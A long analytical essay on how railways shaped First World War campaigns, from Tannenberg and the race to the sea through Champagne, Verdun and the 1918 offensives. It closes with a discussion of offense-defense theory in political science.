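The reinforcements Moltke sent from the west could not have reached East Prussia in time for Tannenberg. Even if he gave the order on 26 August and XI Corps had a double-track line to itself, the corps would first have had to march about 100 kilometers back to the German border, which takes four and a half days. Its 140 trains would have needed 2.8 days to pass, and the journey of some 1,200 kilometers would have taken another 1.7. With loading and unloading, the corps would have been complete on about 4 September, five days after Tannenberg ended and two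 days before the main battle began on the Marne. If it had stayed in the west, it could have marched to the Marne in time.

Both corps did help in the next battle, at the Masurian Lakes, where Hindenburg turned on Rennenkampf. The Germans were now advancing over ground the Russians had held, and Kearsey says they moved only as fast as the damaged railways allowed. They attacked on 8 and 9 September. Rennenkampf began to withdraw on the 10th, and by the 15th he had left East Prussia with heavy losses but without being surrounded. Damaged track was only part of the reason he escaped. Kearsey also mentions a successful Russian counterattack and Ludendorff's decision to hold back I Corps in case the troops beside it needed help.

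### The railways behind each side in the race to the sea

General Erich von Falkenhayn replaced Moltke on 14 September, as the Germans were digging in on the Aisne. His western flank and Joffre's left both ended near Compiègne, north of Paris, and Falkenhayn had no troops between there and the siege of Antwerp. For the next month, each commander sent corps north to get around the end of the other's line. This became known as the race to the sea, although neither side was trying to reach the coast.

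The French could run up to 200 trains a day behind their front, and a corps from the east reached the left flank in five or six days. Even after Maubeuge fell, German trains had to make long detours or wait for repairs. The German Sixth Army, coming from Lorraine, had to share the line through Liège, Brussels and Valenciennes with supply trains and got at most 40 trains a day, so each corps took about four days to pass.

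The gap was probably less than five to one, because the French figure covers a whole network and the German one a single route. But individual journeys show that the French were faster. The German XXI Corps left Lunéville, in Lorraine, on 15 September and reached the Somme on the 24th. The formula gives about five days for a detour of perhaps 750 kilometers at 40 trains a day. The corps took nine, which suggests it lost several days to congestion and the march from the last station. Two Bavarian corps marched the last part of the journey, from Namur and Valenciennes.

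Falkenhayn wanted to pull his right wing back, bring the Sixth Army around and then attack with everything at once. His subordinates General von Bülow of the Second Army and Colonel Gerhard Tappen, the head of operations, objected that this would hand the initiative to the French, who could use undamaged railways. The train figures support their objection. Moving four active corps took 560 trains, or two weeks at 40 trains a day. Even at half their maximum rate, the French could have moved more than a dozen corps in that time, if they had that many to spare. Falkenhayn gave up the withdrawal, and his corps went into battle as they arrived.

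The Germans did have the advantage of being on the inside of the bend in the front, which ran west from Verdun and then turned north near Noyon. A corps on the Aisne could reach the new flank by a fairly short march, while the French had to go around the outside. The German XVIII Corps set out from Reims on 21 September and covered 80 kilometers in under three days. It would hardly have arrived sooner by rail. Its march partly made up for the slow trains from Lorraine.

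### Why nobody got around the flank

| Date | Place | Who tried to get around | Who arrived to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 September | Oise valley, near Noyon | French Sixth Army | German IX Reserve Corps, from Belgium |
| 22–26 September | Roye to Péronne | French Second Army | German II and XVIII Corps from the Aisne front, XXI Corps from Lorraine, I Bavarian Corps from Namur |
| 25–29 September | Albert | German Sixth Army | French X and XXI Corps |
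| 1–4 October | Arras and Douai | French Tenth Army | German corps from three other armies |
| From 10 October | La Bassée to Messines | British, from the Aisne front | German Sixth Army |

The fighting around Péronne shows how this happened. In mid-September Joffre gathered his Second Army south of Amiens, where the trains could unload safely. On 22 September it advanced toward Ham and St. Quentin, which were on the supply lines of the German right wing. It covered most of the remaining distance on foot, against cavalry and the first German corps to arrive. On the 24th the French reached Péronne and crossed the Somme, but the German XXI Corps and I Bavarian Corps arrived the same day and soon pushed them back over the river.

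An attacker coming around a flank has to unload out of the enemy's reach, march to the end of the front, and then go far enough beyond it to threaten something important. If each march is 40 kilometers, the two take almost four days at 22 kilometers a day, even if nobody resists. The defender only has to put troops across the road, and he gets some warning because the attacker's trains take days to unload. Cavalry and older reservists could hold a thin line for a day or two until the next corps arrived.

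Trenches on the Aisne allowed fewer troops to hold each kilometer, so the Germans could take II Corps out of the line and send it to the flank. It is therefore hard to credit the railways alone for the stalemate, because without trenches and modern firepower neither side would have had many corps to spare.

Radio also complicates the comparison, because in both campaigns the side with the better railways had the better information. In France, the French learned from intercepted messages that the Germans were moving troops west, while the Germans relied on spies who were often wrong. Even with both advantages, the French could not attack successfully. Their trains brought corps to the flank faster than the German trains did, but from there the troops had to walk, and the Germans needed to march only far enough to block them.

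By 15 October the Belgian army, retreating from Antwerp, held the river Yser down to the coast. Around the 19th, troops filled the last open ground between the Yser and the rest of the Allied line, and neither side had a flank left to go around.

### Germany between two fronts

Over longer distances, Germany kept an advantage. A corps with a double-track line to itself could go from the Rhineland to East Prussia in about five days. France and Russia had no practical way to exchange troops, because the German fleet closed the Baltic, Turkey's entry into the war closed the Black Sea, and ice shut Archangel from October to May. According to Porte, the Germans switched units between fronts that included France, Russia, the Balkans and Italy. In January 1915 Falkenhayn ordered his western armies to fortify their front so that fewer men could hold it and he could send more divisions east.

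The Allies' best answer to Germany's interior lines was to attack on both fronts at once. Russia lost most of Samsonov's army in its early invasion of East Prussia, but the invasion also drew two German corps away from the Marne. Interior lines let Germany choose where to concentrate its forces, but a corps was no use to either front while it was traveling. Interior lines helped most when one front could safely wait. In September 1914 neither could, because Falkenhayn had an open flank in France and Austria-Hungary, beaten in Galicia, needed help in the east.

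The advantage also stopped near the German border. In October 1914 Hindenburg's troops advanced on Warsaw, beyond their own railway network, and had to retreat. In November they tried to surround a Russian army at Łódź, as they had at Tannenberg. Russian reinforcements arrived in time, and the German force that had gone around the flank had to fight its way out of an encirclement.

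## Why attacks stalled on the trench front, 1915 to 1918

With no flank left to go around on the Western Front, an attacker had to go through the enemy's trenches. Both sides hoped for a breakthrough, an advance through the whole depth of the enemy's defenses into open country. Their infantry could often take the first trenches in a few hours, but until 1918 every attack stopped within a few kilometers. A common explanation is that the defender's reserves arrived by train before the attacker could go farther, but this is right only if the trains arrived before the attack had failed for other reasons.

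### Two clocks

Infantry attacked after a bombardment that usually lasted days. The defenders' next position lay a few kilometers beyond the first, too far for field guns to cut its barbed wire reliably from where they stood. Before the infantry could go on, crews had to drag guns and shells over ground their own bombardment had torn up, signalers had to lay new telephone wire, and gunners had to find their targets again. They had to repeat this work at each position.

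The defender's clock was his reinforcement time, from the order to move until his reserves were in position. If he saw the attack coming and gave the order early, he had a head start. He could close the gap if

**reinforcement time − warning time < attacker's time to get through the last position**

The table shows roughly how long German reserves would take to arrive, based on 1914 rail and marching rates and assuming one double-track line and 35 trains to carry a division's fighting troops.

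| Reserves | Distance | Time to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Battalions in the trenches behind | 3 km on foot | About an hour |
| Division resting behind the front | 22 km on foot | 1 day |
| Fighting troops of one division | 100 km by rail | 1.2 days |
| Fighting troops of one division | 350 km by rail | 1.5 days |
| Fighting troops of a corps | 250 km by rail | 2.1 days |
| Complete corps | 250 km by rail | 3.5 days |

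Distance made little difference to how long it took to move a division by rail, so a commander with good lateral lines could keep a few divisions almost anywhere behind a long front and count on them to reinforce any sector. But no train could bring a division in the first few hours of an attack, so the defense on the first day depended on troops who were already close.

### Champagne and Loos, September 1915

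On 25 September 1915 the French and British launched a large attack in Champagne, east of Paris, and a smaller one to the north in Artois, where the British part became the Battle of Loos. According to The Long, Long Trail's *The Battle of Loos*, the Artois attack was meant to reach important railways around Douai. In Champagne the front ran from east to west, so a French breakthrough could have cut off the German armies farther north.

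Defence in Depth's *German Defence of the Western Front September October 1915* (2015) counts 47 Allied divisions against 15 German ones in the two sectors, and the Allies had about three times as many guns. Germany had sent many units to Russia that summer. It had seven divisions and three brigades in reserve for the whole Western Front, and another four divisions had just come back from the east to rest.

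The attackers needed weeks to prepare. History of War's *Second Battle of Champagne, 25 September-6 November 1915* explains that the Allies had hoped to attack in late August, but building up supplies in Champagne, which included building a new light railway, took much longer than they expected. They postponed the attack to 8 September and then to the 25th, and the Germans used the time to strengthen their second line. *Champagne 1915*, the memoir of a gunner who took over the French Second Army's light railways that August, describes four corps and their supporting troops packing in behind 20 kilometers of front.

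By early September 1915 the Germans expected attacks in both Artois and Champagne. Falkenhayn, in *Erich von Falkenhayn on the Champagne Offensive, September 1915*, writes that the heavy bombardment began on the 21st in Artois and on the 22nd in Champagne. He sent each threatened army an infantry division and heavy batteries, and gave the Third Army, in Champagne, an extra brigade. A division took about a day and a half to arrive by rail, so the bombardment gave him enough warning to move one before the French infantry attacked.

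| Date | The attack | German reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 21–24 September | Bombardment | One division to each army, and a brigade to Champagne |
| 25 September | French take 12 to 13 km of the first position in Champagne; British break in at Loos | Falkenhayn orders three divisions to Champagne and two to Artois |
| 26 September | New attacks gain little | Sixth Army's reserves counterattack at Loos from 1 a.m.; division from Alsace arriving in Champagne (estimate) |
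| 27–29 September | Small, poorly coordinated attacks in Champagne | X Corps arriving in Champagne (estimate) |
| 6–13 October | Large attacks in both sectors fail | Divisions from quiet sectors replace worn-out ones |
| From mid-October | Offensive over | Reinforcements from the Eastern Front |

On the 25th in Champagne, eight French divisions attacked three German divisions and nearly destroyed them. One German commander had to put half-trained men from his recruit depot into the second position. The Third Army's staff considered pulling back its whole front but waited for Falkenhayn, who arrived at noon and ruled it out. He ordered up X Corps, which had just reached Belgium from the east, and a division from Alsace.

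If the orders went out at noon and each force had a line to itself, the Alsace division's first battalions could have arrived the next morning and the last of its fighting troops around midnight. X Corps's fighting troops would have been complete on the afternoon of the 27th, and its supply units a day and a half later. So most of these men were still on their trains when the French attacked again on the 26th. The survivors, the local reserves and the units Falkenhayn had sent during the bombardment stopped the French at the second position. The trains he ordered during the battle can't explain that, but they added three divisions to an army that had begun with seven and a half, which helps explain why three more weeks of attacks did no better.

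The French were also slow for reasons of their own. 1914-1918-online's *Champagne Offensives* (2020) blames their shortage of heavy guns and their reliance on the light 75 mm field gun. Rain on the evening of the 25th turned the shell-torn ground into a marsh, which Falkenhayn thought hurt the attackers more than the defenders. On the night of 28–29 September, a false rumor of a breakthrough led the French command to send in more units, which added to the confusion. Falkenhayn wrote that the attack was "throttled" by the enemy's "own mass". He was defending his decision to leave so many troops in Russia, and his figure of 5,000 French guns is more than twice what others give, but *Champagne Offensives* also describes the crowding.

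The attackers' delay arose over the last few kilometers, where there was no track. In the two battles the French fired about 4.4 million field-gun rounds and 830,000 heavy ones. These would have weighed about 85,000 tons, assuming that a field round weighed 10 kilograms with its packing and a heavy one 50. At the German standard of 600 tons a train, one double-track line could have carried them in three days. Over the last few kilometers, they would have filled about 71,000 horse wagons.

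### The British reserves at Loos

At Loos, five British divisions attacked a single German division at 6:30 in the morning, after releasing chlorine gas. They took the first position, and the German Sixth Army feared a breakthrough because it had few reserves nearby. A pause in the attack that afternoon let the defenders settle into their second position.

The British had two divisions for the next step, the 21st and 24th, but Sir John French had refused to release them to the attacking army before the battle. History of War's *Battle of Loos, 25 September-14 October 1915* puts them six miles from the battlefield on 25 September. Bell Brothers in France's *8th East Yorks at Battle of Loos* (2017), a family-history blog, reports that some of these troops arrived exhausted at 7:30 that evening, nine hours late. The German reserves started their counterattack at one o'clock the next morning.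 The two divisions attacked later that day, after the favorable moment had passed, and lost almost 8,000 men, according to Western Front Association's *Haig and the Battle of Loos*.

The German reserves at Loos that night were close enough to counterattack within 19 hours, so movements over ten kilometers of road lost the British their best chance before any large movement by train could affect the battle. But the Guard Corps was on its way from Belgium. Even if the British reserves had taken the second position on the afternoon of the 25th, they would have had only about two days before the corps's fighting troops arrived.

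The Allies also tried to slow the German trains. In a despatch printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, Sir John French credited airmen with blowing up railways and wrecking trains behind the German lines. According to an account quoted in a forum thread, *Weidenbusch opposite Souain Sept 1915* (2020), German cavalrymen serving as infantry still reached the station at Somme-Py, close behind the Champagne front, on a line that aircraft had already bombed. Roads to the Great War's *Railroads* (2026) explains that bombing was rarely enough because a dense network offers ways around a single broken junction.

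### The attacker's railways on the Somme

The British attacked on the Somme from 1 July to November 1916, with far more artillery than at Loos. Their supply system nearly broke down during the battle, according to the logistics article in 1914-1918-online. Shells went by ship to a French port, by train to a railhead, and then by truck or wagon toward the guns. The stage with the least capacity limited the whole chain. Better trains could not help a battery at the end of a ruined road, and shells would pile up at a port without enough locomotives to haul them away.

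In August 1916 the secretary of state for war, David Lloyd George, sent a transportation mission to France under Sir Eric Geddes, a railway manager. That autumn the army put Geddes in charge of docks, railways, canals, light railways and roads, so that one office could find and fix the worst bottleneck. *Civilian Specialists at War* (Phillips, 2020), a study of Britain's transport experts, describes how the army borrowed methods that British companies had developed for a trading empire. It quotes the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, saying of the 1916 battles that an offensive had become "really like a great industrial undertaking".

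The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *Sir Douglas Haig's Tribute to British Railway Organisation in France* (1933) reprints the figures from Haig's last dispatch. The British had brought 64 locomotives to France in 1916 and more than 1,200 by the end of 1918, while their freight cars rose from 3,840 to 52,600. Between May and October 1918 they ran 1,800 trains a week carrying about 400,000 tons, and their light railways moved another 130,000 tons a week. Light railways mattered most near the front, where engineers could lay narrow track across ground that trucks could not cross. Moving that 130,000 tons ten kilometers by horse wagon, at one round trip a day, would have taken about 15,500 wagons and 62,000 horses.

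The British guns fired far more after the reforms. The logistics article finds a sharp rise in shell tonnage from the second quarter of 1917 and links it to the reorganization, because the army grew only from 1.6 million to just over 2 million men. The shells also became heavier, as the share of tonnage from field guns and light howitzers fell from three-quarters in 1914 to a third by early 1918. Haig's extract reports that the British fired about 42,000 tons on 20 and 21 September alone. It gives no year, but these were the first two days of the Battle of the Menin Road in 1917.

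That battle was part of an offensive near Ypres that gained about eight kilometers in more than three months. The British no longer had a supply crisis, so poor supply cannot have been the only thing that held them back on the Somme. Good railways let the attacker hit the first position extremely hard but helped much less with the next one, because the light railways ended at the old front line and engineers had to extend them across ground the bombardment had destroyed. Firing more shells therefore also slowed the advance that followed.

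### Verdun without its main lines

The French held Verdun although they had lost the use of its main railways. By the end of 1914 the Germans had cut one of the two main lines to the town, at Saint-Mihiel, and could shell the other in the Argonne. According to the Musée du génie's *Le rôle du Génie dans la logistique de la bataille de Verdun*, this left the French with a narrow-gauge local railway, the Meusien, and 60 kilometers of secondary road from Bar-le-Duc.

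From March 1915, nearly a year before the German attack, French engineers rebuilt the Meusien and widened the road to seven meters so that truck convoys could pass each other. By early 1916 the Meusien carried 25,000 to 30,000 tons a month, about three times as much as a year earlier. On 20 February 1916, the day before the attack, the French set up a commission to control all traffic on the road. Captain Doumenc, the deputy head of the army's motor service, had promised to move 12,000 men and 2,000 tons of freight a day.

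The commission had about 3,900 vehicles and ran the road much as a railway staff ran a line. It reserved the road for motor vehicles and divided it into six sections, each with its own repair and signals teams. If drivers could not tow a truck, they pushed it into the ditch. When a thaw turned the road to mud on 28 February, laborers shoveled gravel under the wheels, and the trucks packed it down. Over the whole battle, work gangs laid at least 700,000 tons of stone.

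Horse wagons could not have replaced the trucks. Under the assumptions used for the German supply columns of 1914, moving 2,000 tons a day over 60 kilometers would have taken about 7,700 wagons and 31,000 horses, without carrying any of the 12,000 men. Trucks let the defender bring up troops and supplies faster where there was no suitable railway. But trains still brought most of the troops and shells as far as Bar-le-Duc and Revigny, and trucks covered the last stage. The Meusien carried food, fodder and some shells on 22 trains a day at first and 35 by April.

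Trucks on a road also carried much less than a main line could. The French used 8,000 men to build a new 57-kilometer standard-gauge railway, line 6 bis, which they began on 23 February and opened on 20 June. It could carry 60 trains a day and three times as much freight as the road, so the army sent some of the trucks to the Somme. The museum, which belongs to the army engineers who built the line, credits it with letting the French move from defending to counterattacking. The timing fits, though the Somme offensive also drew German troops and guns away from Verdun.

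Verdun therefore suggests that defenders needed a fast, dependable way to bring up reserves, but not necessarily a railway all the way. It also shows how much depended on preparation, since Doumenc could not have kept his promise if the French had started widening the road only when the attack began.

### Gorlice-Tarnów and the long advance in the east

In May 1915 German and Austro-Hungarian armies broke through the Russian lines between Gorlice and Tarnów in Galicia, and over the following months they pushed the Russians back nearly 450 kilometers. In mid-August the German railway builders were still 125 kilometers behind the new front, according to the logistics article in 1914-1918-online. The German right wing on the Marne had been about as far from its railheads, but the advance in the east continued.

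One reason may be its slow pace. If the 450 kilometers took about four months, the armies averaged under four kilometers a day, compared with 21 or 22 on the way to the Marne. They could stop, bring up shells and attack again. But a thousand wagons could deliver only about 100 tons a day over 125 kilometers, a third of what a corps needed, so even the slow advance must have strained their supply columns.

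The Russian defenders were also slow to react. A corps of German size would have needed almost 11 days to move 300 kilometers on a Russian single-track line, compared with three and a half days on a German double-track line. While the corps was moving, an attacker averaging four kilometers a day would have advanced about 40 kilometers in the Russian case and less than 15 in the German one.

The comparison fits the idea that railways decided how far attackers got, but the east differed from the west in other ways. The front was so long that neither side could man it as densely as in France, and the Russians were very short of shells. The Germans had also massed guns for a bombardment on a scale that was new to them, and Falkenhayn later measured the shelling in Champagne against it. With so many differences, we cannot tell from the advance from Gorlice which one mattered most. The advance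 does rule out the simplest version of the claim, that any retreating defender gains an advantage over his attacker by falling back toward his own stations.

### The offensives of 1918

On 21 March 1918 the Germans attacked the British around St. Quentin in Operation Michael, their first big offensive in the west since Verdun. They broke through the trench system and advanced about 60 kilometers in 15 days, to Villers-Bretonneux. Davie calculates that they covered the first 23 kilometers, to the Somme, in four days, at about six kilometers a day. The remaining 37 took 11 days, at between three and four a day. Beyond the river they were crossing the battlefield of 1916, where the roads and villages were in ruins.

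The German army had also lost much of its transport. A division had 4,368 horses and 554 vehicles in 1914, and Davie puts the 1918 figures at 1,600 horses and 350 vehicles. The 1918 division had fewer field guns but many more machine guns, along with 76 mortars. It had half as many horses per man, and four horses pulled each field gun instead of six. The attackers could break into the enemy line but could not quickly bring up what they needed to keep advancing.

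The Allies meanwhile had time to bring up reserves. In 15 days, a single French line running 48 trains a day could carry 720 trains, enough for 24 divisions at 30 trains each. The Allies did not have 24 divisions to spare, so rail capacity did not limit how many they could send. They also had far more trucks than in 1914. The French motor reserve of 1918 had 20 groups, each able to carry an infantry brigade. According to the Musée du génie, these groups could move a fifth of the army's large formations in a few days, and the Germans had nothing comparable.

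The British were vulnerable, however, because two large railway yards, at Amiens and Hazebrouck, handled much of the traffic behind their front, according to Roads to the Great War. Trains between the southern ports and the northern part of the front had to cross the Somme near Amiens, and Phillips maps the crossings west of the city that the British could have used instead. Villers-Bretonneux is about 16 kilometers from Amiens. In April the Germans attacked farther north, along the river Lys, and stopped a few miles short of Hazebrouck.

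Roads to the Great War argues that the failure to concentrate on these two junctions may have been one of Germany's great missed opportunities. The argument is plausible, because taking Amiens would have directly slowed Allied reinforcement. But a junction only helps an attacker who can reach it before the reserves arrive. At the pace of its last 11 days, Michael would have needed almost five more days to reach Amiens, while the Allies kept reinforcing. Ludendorff also seems to have made the city his main objective only after the offensive had begun to slow. An attack aimed at Amiens from the first day might have got there, though it would still have had to contend with tired horses and ruined ground.

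The Allies began their own attacks on 8 August. Between then and the armistice on 11 November, the British front moved from near Amiens to Mons, about 120 kilometers in 95 days, or 1.3 kilometers a day. This was slower than Michael and far slower than the German advance of 1914, so railway troops had more time to lay track. During 1918 the British built or rebuilt 2,340 miles (3,770 km) of standard-gauge track, an average of about ten kilometers a day, though much of it was for sidings and extra lines behind the front.

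The Allies advanced faster than this average in the last few weeks, when the Germans retreated and destroyed track and bridges as they went. Trucks had to fill the growing gap between the working railways and the troops, and they broke down, as the Germans' trucks had in 1914. In the Meuse-Argonne offensive of that autumn, the American army at times had half its available trucks out of service. It used 219 makes and models of vehicle in France, and no depot could stock parts for all of them. The Allies still had shells to keep attacking. British trains brought about 700,000 tons of them between August and the armistice, a fifth of everything British guns fired in France during the whole war.

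Shortly before the armistice, the Americans in the Meuse-Argonne offensive also cut the railway from Metz through Sedan to Mézières, the main supply route for the southern part of the German front. The Germans had failed to take the equivalent junctions from the British in the spring, when the British still had reserves to defend them.

### How much the railways explain

The table compares the main cases. The distances are approximate.

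| Attack | Defender's transport | Defender's reserves | Ground taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne, 1915 | Good railways | Few, but arriving within days | 3–4 km |
| Gorlice-Tarnów, 1915 | Sparse railways | Short of shells, on a long front | 450 km |
| Verdun, 1916 | Trucks and a narrow railway | Plentiful | Under 10 km |
| Operation Michael, 1918 | Good railways and many trucks | Strong | 60 km |
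| Allied advance, 1918 | Good railways until the last weeks | Running out | 120 km |

Firepower is the most common rival explanation. Machine guns and artillery made it deadly to cross open ground, so a few survivors could hold up a large force. In Champagne even recruits helped to hold the second position. Without that resistance the trains from Alsace and Belgium would have arrived too late, as Falkenhayn acknowledged when he gave his soldiers most of the credit. But firepower also helped attackers, whose guns repeatedly smashed the first position. It better explains why attackers advanced slowly than why fresh divisions were waiting for them whenever they were ready to continue.

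Attackers probably missed their best opportunities because of poor communications. Once the infantry left its trenches, its commanders often didn't know where it was, while the defender's telephone lines to the rear were more likely to survive. The National Army Museum says the British could not exploit their success at Loos because of supply and communications problems and late reinforcements. Better information might have got the reserves there in time. But the Allies advanced in 1918 without having solved the problem of communicating with advancing infantry, so poor communications alone cannot explain why earlier attacks stalled.

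Troop density is harder to separate from the railways. In Champagne the French put nearly half a million men on 30 kilometers of front, or about 16 men per meter. The logistics article in 1914-1918-online argues that the west's dense population and railways made such armies possible, and made them necessary because the enemy could do the same. On this view the railways contributed to the stalemate both by supplying the crowded front every day and by bringing reserves to any gap. The eastern front fits the argument, as it had fewer railways and fewer men per kilometer, and it moved much farther.

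The closest test of how much reserves mattered is Champagne, where the French Fourth Army attacked in both 1915 and 1918. In 1918 it broke through and advanced toward Sedan, although the German railways behind the front were largely the same and the defenders had many more machine guns. By then, Germany had used up many of its best troops in five offensives between March and July, and influenza had debilitated 139,000 soldiers by June. The Allies were also attacking in several sectors within days of each other, so a division that the Germans sent by train to one sector could not defend another.

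## When faster preparation strengthens defense

In August 1914, trains took 34 German corps to the western frontier to prepare an attack. A month later, similar trains helped stop that attack by taking the French IV Corps to Paris. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether any technology reliably favors attackers or defenders, and railways are one of their standard cases.

### What it means for defense to have the advantage

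*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis as the foundation of the subject. Jervis asked why states that only want to be safe end up frightening each other. An army raised for protection can usually also invade, so the neighbors arm too, and everyone may end up less secure. Jervis thought the severity of this security dilemma depended on two questions.

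The first question is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. To judge this, Jervis asked how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar an enemy spends on forces that could attack, and whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it has or wait to be attacked. The second question is whether outsiders can tell preparations for defense from preparations for attack. A fixed fort, for example, cannot cross a border as a tank can.

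| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous, because peaceful states have to act like aggressors | States frighten each other, but all can be fairly safe |
| Preparations look different | Attack is possible, but gives warning | Safest |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous case, because its leaders believed attackers had the advantage and saw little difference between preparing to attack and preparing to defend. He argued that if they had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in the safest case.

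That second claim is hard to accept in full, because people could seldom tell a defensive railway from an offensive one. According to *Railroads Mobilization*, the Prussian general staff influenced the building of the Minden–Cologne line in the late 1840s so that the army could mobilize quickly against France. The same line could have carried troops to defend the Rhine or to cross it. *War, Technology, and Industrial Change, 1850–1914* describes the elder Moltke's reforms as meant to do more than secure Prussia's defenses. A few features showed more clearly which purpose a railway served. Russia's broad gauge slowed an invader in either direction, and the new German lines near Aachen, which alarmed the French generals, led toward Belgium. A lateral line is probably the closest thing to a purely defensive railway, though both sides used theirs to attack in the race to the sea.

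### Where Van Evera and Lieber put railways

Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) lists railroads, repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire among the inventions that gave defenders a large and growing advantage before 1914. Yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage, and Van Evera considers this mistake a principal cause of the war.

Some of the reasoning he quotes was very poor. Ferdinand Foch, the later French marshal, imagined two thousand men attacking one thousand. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the margin is ten thousand, so Foch concluded that better firearms helped the attack. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and the calculation leaves out the defenders' cover. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi thought that as armies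 grew, defensive measures would take longer, because large masses are hard to move. That was a reasonable worry for a defender without lateral rail lines, but Joffre had them, and he brought IV Corps from Verdun to Paris in four or five days.

Keir Lieber, the theory's best-known critic, doubts that anyone can sort technologies as offensive or defensive. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examined railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and *War and the Engineers* (Lieber 2008) extended the argument. According to Damon Coletta's review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber took the core of the theory to be that greater mobility favors offense and greater firepower favors defense. That makes railways a candidate for an offensive technology, whereas Van Evera had classed them as defensive.

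Coletta reports that Lieber found, in case after case, that armies could use new mobility for defense as well as offense, though Lieber accepts that technology can occasionally favor one side. The railway wars support his finding on mobility. Trains helped Prussia attack in 1866 and 1870 and helped France defend itself in 1914, so classifying railways as either offensive or defensive would be wrong for at least one of these wars.

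Coletta mainly objects that Lieber separates equipment from organization and doctrine, while Van Evera considers them together. Lieber defends the separation on the grounds that equipment is easier to measure and that powerful armies soon learn to use what they have. Coletta answers with Adam Stulberg and Michael Salomone's study of the German army between the world wars, which describes a long process of reorganization and experiment that some armies managed sooner than others. The war of 1870 also supports Coletta. France and Prussia were both great powers with good railways, but the French sent off trains half empty. The argument for sorting technologies therefore looks weak unless it covers who runs the equipment and where it works, as well as the equipment itself.

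Drawing on newer historical work, Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007) also argues that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and went to war knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In this account, they neither misjudged modern weapons nor attacked for fear that an enemy would move first. Jack Snyder replied in Snyder and Lieber's *Correspondence* (2008). The younger Moltke came to expect a long war, which fits Lieber's view. But Van Evera points out that the Germans apparently attacked Liège when they did to forestall Belgian preparations to defend it. The German right wing depended on the rail lines that met there, so the railways created pressure to move early even if the generals expected a long war.

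Whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely is a separate, broader dispute. Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. James Fearon checked this claim against European wars in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) and called the support "decidedly mixed". He counts in its favor the peace between major powers since nuclear weapons arrived and the fact that states sharing a border fight much more often. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, uses "offense-defense theory" as the name for a collection of hypotheses, so one of them can fail without the others. The campaigns of 1914 to 1918 give better evidence about how railways affected holding ground than about the causes of war.

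### Two effects of the same trains

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. It also proposes treating the advantage of striking first as a separate concept, an approach Garfinkel and Dafoe follow. The distinction is useful here because railways seem to have increased the advantage of moving first while also making territory more expensive to take.

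**Faster initial concentration** of armies created the advantage of moving first. The elder Moltke's *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* shows that he wanted railways to make up for Prussia's smaller numbers. Faster trains made any head start worth more. Suppose two equal armies concentrate at the same steady rate, and one starts two days before the other. The table compares them when the earlier army is complete.

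| Time each army needs to concentrate | Share of the later army in place | Ratio of forces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 90 percent | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 days | 80 percent | 1.25 to 1 |
| 5 days | 60 percent | 1.7 to 1 |

The last ratio is close to the one Derrick's figures give for the frontier in 1870, though Prussia's lead came from organization rather than an early start.

Van Evera writes that the incentive to move first depends on three things: how secretly a side can mobilize or attack, how much doing so changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio allows it to take or hold. Railways greatly increased the effect on the ratio of forces but did much less to increase the territory a side could take or hold. In the example, the later army is complete two days after the earlier one however fast the trains run, and an army on foot covers about 44 kilometers in that time. In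 the west in 1914, neither side had much of a head start, because France and Germany both ordered mobilization on 1 August. The pressure was stronger between Germany and Russia. Every improvement to Russian railways shortened the time Germany had to beat France, which gave the German staff a reason to prefer war sooner.

Faster reinforcement made ground harder to take. An attacker on foot could have advanced about 270 kilometers in the time it took to move a German corps 300 kilometers on a double-track line at 1870 train rates, but only about 80 kilometers at 1914 rates. The attacker's pace beyond the railhead hardly changed between those years.

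The advantage of concentrating first ends within days or weeks, once the other army has assembled, but the advantage in reinforcement lasts as long as the defender keeps his railway lines and has troops to send along them. In 1870 Prussia won battles before the French had properly assembled, and the French never recovered. In 1914 the French lost the opening battles too, but they still had an army with a working railway behind it, and the Germans still had to advance a long way on foot.

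### How the balance changes with the size of the armies

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance also depends on how much both sides invest, which many definitions ignore. They quote one by Sean Lynn-Jones, in which the balance is 3:1 if an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million. But the ratio need not stay the same as spending grows, so $6 million may not be just enough against $2 million. A wall along half a border gives a defender little protection, because the attacker will go around it. With twice the money he can close the border, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first.

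The paper tests the idea with a simple model of an invasion. The attacker can strike at several points along the front, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each one. In the model, the attacker must outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly, while the attacker concentrates his at as few points as he can. The table uses the paper's example of ten points and applies its formula to armies of equal size. One unit is the largest force that fits at one point.

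| Size of each army | Attackers per attacked point | Defenders per point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 units | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 units | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 units | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 units | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding troops to both sides helps the attacker at first, because he can exploit more gaps, but later helps the defender, because the gaps close. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. A much more complex 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, produced the same pattern. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart had argued in 1960 that a defender needs some minimum density of troops to cover a front.

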